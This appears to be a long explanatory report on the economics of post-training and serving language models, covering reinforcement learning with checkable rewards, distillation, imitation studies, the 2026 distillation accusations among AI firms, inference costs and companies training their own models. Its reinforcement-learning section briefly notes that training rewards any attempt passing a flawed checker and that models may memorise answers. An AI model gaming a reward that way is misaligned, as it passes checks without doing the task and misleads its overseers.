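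Even the best version missed more than half of the questions about the documents. A company that only wants answers from its own files may do better by searching them and putting the relevant passages in the prompt. A company that needs continued pretraining has an advantage if it starts from Olmo 3, because it can mix in the original pretraining data.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

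For some tasks, a program can check an answer even if nobody has written out a solution. It can compare a number with the correct result, or run tests on a piece of code. In reinforcement learning with such a reward, the model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version of the method, gives each attempt

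advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempts have an advantage of +1.7 and the others −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a solution has nine good steps and fails because of one mistake, training discourages all ten steps.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so reinforcement learning depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems. The model also learns very little from each attempt, because "right or wrong" is a single bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab therefore expected even very small LoRA adapters to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning,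 and they did in its experiments.

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at problems takes most of the computing. Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $36,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult school competition problems, rose from 55.0% to 67.6%.

The method can fail when the checker has flaws, because training rewards any attempt that passes. Models that practise the same problem repeatedly may simply memorise the final answer. Models also tend to lose skills from one stage of reinforcement learning during the next.

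### Distillation from outputs and from probabilities

In its simplest form, distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote, which saves the cost of paying people to write them.

If the developer can run the teacher itself, it can use the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then lowers the divergence between teacher and student at each position:

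divergence = Σ q(v) × log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "warm" 50% of the time, "sunny" 30% and "cold" 20%. Training on these probabilities gives the student all three numbers at once. A written answer contains only one of the words, so the student would need many answers to learn the proportions.

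A model can be trained on a teacher model's written answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary. With enough samples, both methods lead to the same target. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on written answers takes less computation per token because it avoids computing the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing every probability for a million tokens of text would take about 300 gigabytes. Commercial services usually withhold these probabilities, so training on them normally requires an open-weight teacher or one that the developer owns.

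In both forms the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When it later makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation it never saw in training, and further mistakes follow. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade every token:

reward for a token = log q − log p

where q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. The teacher only has to read the answer, which is much cheaper than writing one, and its grades show where the student went wrong.

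The Qwen team compared the methods from the same starting point, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after distillation from outputs | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

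The 1,800 GPU-hours do not include the compute used to create the teacher. In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned a Qwen base model on 400,000 written answers, which gave 60% on AIME 2024, and then raised this to 70% with on-policy distillation. It estimated that reaching 70% with more written answers instead would have taken about 2 million of them and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The higher figure includes the compute used to generate the answers. Both figures are extrapolated from a trend, so the true saving could be smaller or larger.

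On-policy distillation can also be unstable. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) describes updates that grow out of control. In *On Policy Distillation*, jianyuh (2026) summarises research that found the usual version brittle on long tasks. That version compares only the token the student wrote at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a compromise that compares the student's few most likely tokens at each position, which gives a fuller signal without comparing the whole vocabulary.

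### Whether imitation copies ability or only style

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600, and in the team's own blind test it won 90 of 179 comparisons with the OpenAI model. Similar projects followed, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

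Gudibande and colleagues trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and consisted mostly of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

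On benchmarks, however, training on the broad collection of conversations did not help. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fell to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores for coding and general knowledge did not improve either. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and nearly all the imitations' answers sounded authoritative. The crowd workers often could not spot confident mistakes.

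Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would help open-source developers more than further imitation would. But they also found that imitation worked when it was narrow, an exception that later became important. When they trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap with ChatGPT.

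Two projects in early 2025 made imitation look much more powerful. In the first, s1, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The choice of examples mattered, since training on 1,000 problems picked at random from the same pool gave only 37%.

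DeepSeek worked on a larger scale, fine-tuning several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its reasoning model R1. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 math exam, and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 69.7%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which scored 47%, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on the examples scored 72.6%.

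Style cannot explain these scores, since a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. The student models were now trained on the teacher's full reasoning, and the base models were far better. A thousand worked problems contain very little mathematics, so the model in s1 must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the examples trained it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. This fits the 2023 view that ability comes mainly from the base model, but the earlier paper's pessimism about open models is less justified now that anyone can download a strong base model.

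### Results in 2026

Small models have since become very good at narrow tasks. VibeThinker-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 after post-training that combined reinforcement learning and self-distillation. It scored only 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where several larger models exceed 80%. Raschka adds in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that its developers did not train it to use tools or publish its total cost, and that outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributed. The gap between the two scores suggests that mathematical reasoning is easier to fit into a small model than broad scientific knowledge.

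The leading open-weight developers now use distillation mainly to combine skills. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each domain with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to merge the experts into one model. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For GLM-5, Z.ai used earlier copies of the model as teachers to recover skills that had weakened between training stages. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so they are better only because each has specialised.

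A small organisation can use the same techniques on rented hardware. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) reported an experiment that used on-policy distillation to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model kept its performance while reasoning more briefly, which makes each answer cheaper to generate.

### How a leader's spending lowers its rivals' costs

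Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work. Once a good strategy has been found, a student model can learn it without repeating the search. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps and distillation took fewer than 10. The distillation steps were also smaller, so distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

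Whoever pays for the search therefore also lowers the cost for everyone who can learn from the resulting model. If costs fall sixfold a year, a follower with $1 million would wait 2.6 years for a capability that costs $100 million today. If learning from the leader's model cut the cost by another factor of ten, the wait would be 1.3 years.

A leading developer earns little when a competitor trains on its model's answers. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the bill would have been about $390,000, while Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. This comparison overstates MiniMax's savings, because the exchanges would have transferred only some of Claude's skills and MiniMax still had to pay for its own base model, experiments and training. But the price of a token covers the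 cost of producing an answer and some of the research, and does not reflect the answer's value as training data for a competitor.

The 50- to 100-fold saving comes from a student that shared its teacher's base model and had full access to the teacher's probabilities, which a rival of a closed model doesn't have. If copying took away enough of the leading developers' revenue, they would have less reason to pay for the next model, and followers would have less to copy. Leading developers can also respond to copying by restricting who may use their models or hiding the models' reasoning.

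Some developers deliberately let others use their models as teachers for new ones. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights that are used this way, and the experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS depended on such models. When the licence allows this use, nobody needs separate permission. The disputes of 2026 concern closed models whose owners forbid it.

### The complaints of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to competitors using it to acquire capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also warned that the resulting models would probably lack its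 safeguards. According to Reuters reporting carried by Euronext, MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

In covering the complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic itself had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

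In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that distillation was a standard industry technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

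On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Other AI experts objected that the officials had shown no evidence and that copyright does not cover a model's output.

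Xian's dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's public answers. They do not rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can take hours, or the use of earlier American models. The accusation covered those models too, but the officials had not published evidence to settle the matter.

On September 8, several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which it said Chinese firms had been doing "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, 2026). The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows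 countermeasures*, 2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

How much the accused companies gained is unclear. An article in Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with far less compute. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the gain, since 1,000 well-chosen examples nearly doubled a model's score in s1, while tens of thousands of ordinary ChatGPT conversations added almost no ability in the 2023 experiments. To estimate the gain, an outsider would need to know what the companies asked, which answers they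 kept, and how their models performed without those answers.

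## What it costs to run a model for users

A company that has trained, adapted or downloaded a model pays for computing every time somebody uses it. These payments can quickly exceed the cost of adapting the model. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 answers costs about a dollar in computing, but running one H100 to serve it costs $48 a day at $2 an hour.

### Where the cost comes from

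A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. In the second, decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages take roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, but decoding for a single user wastes most of the chip. A GPU has to fetch a weight from memory before it can calculate with it, and it has to fetch all the weights again for every new token. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per weight takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so

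maximum speed for one user = 3.35 trillion / 16 billion ≈ 210 tokens per second

The chip's arithmetic units could handle about 62,000 tokens a second, so they are idle more than 99% of the time. During prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for many prompt tokens. This is one reason services charge less for input than output. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists its V4-Flash model at $0.44 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours.

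The other large demand on memory is stored context. To generate a token, a transformer needs information about every earlier token in the conversation. The server keeps this information in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate it each time. For a standard transformer,

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the key and the value that the cache holds for each token. Heads are the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so at 2 bytes per number, every token takes up about 131,000 bytes. A conversation of 2,000 tokens takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, and one of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 gigabytes, almost as much as the weights. Once the weights are loaded, an H100 has room for about 240 of the short conversations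 but only four of the long ones.

### What lowers the cost

Batching makes the biggest difference to cost because the server fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token of many users' answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 300 simultaneous users, and long conversations usually fill the memory well before that. Large batches make each user wait longer, so hosts charge less to customers who can wait. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a price list from a company that hosts open models, gives $3.96 per million output tokens for immediate answers and $1.98 for answers within 24 hours.

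Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Flash activates 13 billion of its 284 billion, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. The server still has to hold all 284 billion in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Different users' tokens also activate different parameters, so a busy server still fetches most of them and needs a large batch so that many tokens share each fetch.

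This design therefore suits hosts with a lot of traffic. NeuronFeed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight GPUs each. At $3 per GPU-hour, the minimum installation would cost about $140,000 a month, even if few people used it.

Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, in 4 bits instead of 16, cuts the space they take up to a quarter and lets the chip fetch them four times as fast. In the example above, this raises the limit for a single user from 210 to about 840 tokens a second. Rounding the weights can make the model less accurate, so operators have to test the compressed version on their own tasks.

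The same compression works on stored context. Prime Intellect, a company that trains and serves open models, stores its cache in a 4-bit format, according to the AI-written article *Prime Intellect открыла слой инференса для чужих моделей* (ByteMaster, 2026). It also runs prefill and decoding on separate chips, which the company says shortened the longer pauses between tokens by about 40%. Changes in a model's design can save even more. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4 needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache memory that its V3.2 needed (Codersera, *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent*, 2026).

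A host can also store processed context between requests. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server loads the stored result and processes only the new text. This matters most for agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the results. ByteMaster describes a workload in which each step adds about 6,000 tokens to a prompt of 140,000. At V4-Flash's peak prices, the input for one step costs 6.4 cents if the host processes everything again and less than half a cent if it reuses the stored part.

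The remaining savings come from using a weaker model where it is good enough. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of the capability of the most expensive ones for one-sixth of the cost. A company can install a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If a share e of requests is easy,

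average cost = e × cheap model's cost + (1 − e) × expensive model's cost

If 70% of requests go to a model that costs one-sixth as much, the average cost falls by 58%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports a similar saving at the American telecommunications company AT&T, which cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%. The saving shrinks if the router sends hard requests to the cheaper model, because the company must then pay for a second attempt or accept a worse answer.

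### Why small operators buy from a shared host

The cost of running a server depends heavily on how busy it is:

cost per million tokens = hourly server price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that people use. Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $24 an hour and can generate 10,000 tokens a second across all its users.

| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
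|---|---|
| 100% | $0.67 |
| 50% | $1.33 |
| 25% | $2.67 |
| 10% | $6.67 |

A small company will struggle to reach utilisation above the bottom rows of the table. If its staff use the model only during a 40-hour working week, utilisation can't exceed 24%, even with the server full for all of those hours. The company also has to buy enough capacity for its busiest moments. A shared host combines customers whose busy periods fall at different times, and it can sell the quiet hours at a discount.

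DeepSeek openly charges half as much outside its peak hours, which are weekday working hours in China. An American customer could therefore do nearly all its daytime work at the lower price.

The formula also shows when a company should run its own server. If a host charges $1.32 per million tokens, the server in the example breaks even at about 50% utilisation, or roughly 440 million tokens a day. If the host charges $3.96, the server breaks even at 17%. A real comparison would use the particular model's speed and count input tokens separately.

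Server rental is only part of the cost of self-hosting. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes companies that first had to choose a model, decide how to host it, test it thoroughly and perhaps fine-tune it. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a company has "a decent amount of traffic" and data from its users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers. The most common difficulty they named with open models was the high cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling.

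A company can avoid much of this work by paying a host to run an open model. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found that many American users of Chinese models use paid hosts, which keep their data in the United States. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open models faster than they start running them on their own servers.

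Companies that share a host can still use customised models. Fireworks, a hosting company, says over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. Low-rank adapters make this cheaper because a host can keep one copy of a base model in memory, attach each customer's small adapter to it, and process many customers' requests in one batch. A company that changes every weight needs a separate copy of the whole model, and so again faces the problem of keeping a server busy.

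### How far prices have fallen

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calculates that the price of using a "GPT-4-class" model fell about 60-fold in the 45 months to September 2026, or about threefold a year. At each date, Mozilla takes the cheapest model in that class and combines its list prices for input and output into one figure. The data come from the investment firm a16z, Epoch AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis and the sellers' price pages.

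The starting point of this series is doubtful. Forty-five months before September 2026 is December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* gives the starting price in Mozilla's July edition as $20 per million tokens and the final price as $0.40. Silicon Canals cites Stanford's AI Index for the same $20 price in November 2022, but for a model at the level of the weaker GPT-3.5. Mozilla's early figures may therefore describe a weaker model than its later ones. NeuronFeed's summary of the Mozilla report also gives a 112-fold fall from GPT-4's launch price of $45, or about fourfold a year.

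Prices fell much faster by other measures. In Stanford's figures, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 by October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

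The estimates differ partly because some use harder tests than others. a16z tracked the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Small models now reach that score easily, but they may still be worse at other work than the older models they replace in the comparison. These price series can therefore overstate the savings for a product that needs broad ability.

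All these figures are also prices per token, so they don't show what a finished task costs. If a newer model charges a third as much per token but writes three times as many tokens before it answers, the customer saves nothing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore compares the cost of running entire benchmarks.

A price also includes the seller's profit or loss. Prices can fall because inference has become more efficient or because competitors have accepted lower margins. Price drops that come from lower margins are easier to reverse.

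### The price rise of August 2026

On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices sharply. Mozilla calls it the first rise in the list price of an open model. The table compares DeepSeek's earlier prices per million tokens with its new peak prices.

| | V4-Flash before | V4-Flash at peak | V4-Pro before | V4-Pro at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input the host has stored | $0.0028 | $0.014 | $0.0036 | $0.044 |
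| New input | $0.14 | $0.44 | $0.435 | $1.32 |
| Output | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.87 | $3.96 |

Even off-peak, output now costs more than twice as much as before. The largest increase, for stored input on V4-Pro, matches the 1,100% in the headline of Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). If each step of the agent workload that ByteMaster describes also produced 1,000 tokens of output, a step on V4-Pro would have cost 0.4 cents before the rise and 1.8 cents now at peak hours.

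DeepSeek said it was raising prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Demand for computing was outpacing supply at the time, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Caixin Global saw the increase as a break from a long price war among Chinese developers. DeepSeek remained much cheaper than frontier models such as Anthropic's Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens.

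If the developer of an open model raises its price, customers can move to another host, but they may not save money. Doubleword, for example, charges DeepSeek's peak price for immediate answers from V4-Pro. But it lists V4-Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens, well below what DeepSeek charges for the version it released in July.

Hardware has also become more expensive. GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Memory chips are scarce, which is likely to raise the price of inference servers because they need a lot of memory for weights and stored context.

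Token prices can still fall if each server produces more tokens or if sellers accept lower margins. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, weighted by the number of tokens sold, fell 39% between October and November. This average can also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its prices.

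### Why bills rise while prices fall

Between October and November, the number of paid tokens rose 79%, so total spending grew 8% despite the lower average price. Over a longer period, daily use in China alone has grown roughly a thousandfold, to more than 140 trillion tokens, according to Hale (2026) in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*.

Agents are a major reason. *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coding agent repeatedly reads a project's files, makes a plan, runs tools, inspects the results and changes the code. Each step sends the model the accumulated history again. If an agent starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens, adds 6,000 at each step and takes 20 steps, then

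total input = 20 × 20,000 + 6,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 1.54 million tokens

The last prompt is only 134,000 tokens long, but the model has received most of that text many times. The total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps can almost quadruple it.

Reusing stored context removes most of this cost. With it, the whole agent task costs about 10.5 cents at V4-Flash's peak prices, assuming 1,000 tokens of output per step. A simple question with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output costs less than a tenth of a cent, so the agent task is about 120 times as expensive. If prices fell threefold a year, it would take more than four years for the agent task to cost what the simple question costs today.

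The dating app Tinder's AI spending rose from a rate of about $1 million a year in January to $10 million a year in July, according to a September 27 Financial Times report cited in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026). The effective price that businesses in general paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September, according to data from the expense platform Ramp cited in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). If Tinder's average price fell by as much between January and July, its token use must have grown about 17-fold.

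Tinder responded by moving some requests from non-technical users to open models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a longer account of the same article, reports that Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he did not want another tenfold increase. He considered today's frontier models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. If he is right, Tinder would gain little on those tasks from a more capable model and could wait for a cheaper one to match today's frontier models.

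Tinder's parent company, Match Group, also limits its employees' AI use directly. It budgeted $5 million for AI in 2026 and has since roughly doubled that, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Implements AI Spending Budgets for Employees*. Its average software engineer uses about $600 worth of tokens a month, and employees need a specific reason to use the most expensive models.

Companies that resell AI in their products make less profit when token use rises, unless they can charge customers more. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the legal-software company Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June.

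Careful engineering can keep costs from rising. The ride-hailing company Uber cut its cost per request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, partly by using hosted open models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Its total bill has stayed flat since March, even though its use has grown substantially.

AT&T uses about 45 billion tokens a day. At that volume, a difference of $1 per million tokens adds up to about $16 million a year. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models handled 20% of the company's AI use by May. By late September their share was about 40%, and the company planned to reach 70% within a year, according to accounts of the Financial Times report.

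AT&T also has enough traffic to avoid the utilisation problem. If open models handle 40% of its tokens, they process 18 billion a day, enough to keep about 21 of the example servers fully busy. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* explains that the company can run open models in its own data centres, which lowers its costs further.

AT&T's overall savings are harder to determine. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, told Tan that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year, but told Dow Jones that savings of 80% to 90% applied to "certain applications". The 56% that PYMNTS reports covers coding and some other tasks. AT&T's own figures describe maximum savings or selected uses, so the average saving is probably smaller. AT&T also expects to keep paying for closed models. Holmes reports in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb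 Anthropic Bills* that the company intends to stop its staff's bills for Anthropic and OpenAI models from growing by moving more work to open ones.

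## Software companies that train their own models

AT&T cut its costs mostly by sending work to models that other organisations had trained. Some software companies train custom models for their own products. Almost all of them start from open weights.

### Why a subscription business would train a model

A company that sells software by subscription usually collects a fixed fee from each customer. Extra use of ordinary software costs the company almost nothing, but when the software relies on a rented model, every extra request adds to what the company owes the model's supplier.

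Harvey, whose software reads and drafts documents for law firms, ran into this problem in 2026. Its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50%, meaning that the cost of delivering the product rose from about half of its revenue to about one and a half times its revenue. According to Constantin, customers' use surged after Harvey updated its agents in March, and the company's token use has grown twentyfold this year.

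Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin, which uses a model to rewrite each customer's question in a standard form before searching for an answer. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in early 2026 that renting models such as GPT-4.1 for this step had cost perhaps $250,000 a month. He said a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters saved almost all of that, but he was speaking from memory. Fin's website gives a cost reduction of only 12.5% for its issue summariser compared with frontier models. The two figures can't describe the same saving, so the true amount is uncertain.

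A specialised model can also answer faster. Intercom told VentureBeat that its answering model, Fin Apex 1.0, replies in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest competitor. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, runs its SWE-1.7 model on Cerebras hardware at 1,000 tokens a second, according to Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-1.7*. But Intercom found, to its surprise, that slower answers led to more resolved queries. Speed matters more on the telephone, for which Intercom trains a lighter version of its model.

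Training also gives a company closer control over its model's behaviour. Reid cares a lot about when Fin should hand a conversation to a person. His team spent a long time writing rules for this into the prompt, then got more precise control by fine-tuning.

Software companies also hold records that general model developers lack. Intercom knows which answers solved a customer's problem. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and coding agents work, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. By that logic, a company that sells only a coding tool would rather not use the space for everything a general chatbot has to know.

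Companies can't use all of their customers' data. Intercom removes identifying details and excludes some customers, including those with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. Harvey used no customer data to train its first model. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and to grade how well models reasoned through them. A company without usable customer records can therefore still pay people to create training data.

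Depending on a supplier is riskier when the supplier competes for the same customers. OpenAI has invested in Harvey and sells it models, but it has also hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to lead its own legal business. Anthropic offers lawyers a document-review plug-in. 凤凰网's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra sees such suppliers as future competitors, and adds that a company with its own model can negotiate prices from a stronger position. Cursor buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI and competes with their coding tools. The market researcher IDC (2026) similarly argued that having its own model would give Cursor more control over its margins and release schedule.

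Harvey's move lets it avoid the closed supplier's mark-up, but it still pays for chips every time a lawyer uses the model. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to describe the move as turning a variable cost into a fixed one.

Constantin reports that by September 2026, Intercom's competitor Decagon was sending 80% of customer queries to its own models, and Abridge was building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights. Ramp, the expense platform, was considering training a model for the first time. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago".

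### From a base model to a working product

Many companies try cheaper options before they commit to a large training project. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, began with commercial models and low-rank adapters. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports that the adapted models improved at the target tasks and got worse at others. The software company C3 AI has a programming framework that does not appear in public training data. A model that could only look up the framework's documentation passed 11% of C3's coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60%, but took about two minutes per response.

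Once a company decides to train a model, it tests candidate base models on its own work. For Composer 2, Cursor measured how well each candidate predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase, how much it knew about programming and how well it kept track of a program's state. Cursor also considered how efficiently it could serve each model. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and activates 32 billion per token (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Thomson Reuters chose Qwen based on its own tests. Reid's team distrusts public benchmarks, because developers can accidentally train on the questions, and likes to try a candidate on real customer conversations before spending money on training it.

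If the base model lacks knowledge, the company's next step is continued pretraining. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens drawn from a much larger collection of legal, regulatory and news text. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 mostly on code, first with inputs of 32,000 tokens and then up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning.

Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining was worth its cost. It applied the same recipe to a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute, then gave each version identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better also earned higher rewards. Three versions of one small model provide limited evidence, but a company would want this comparison before paying for the full-size run.

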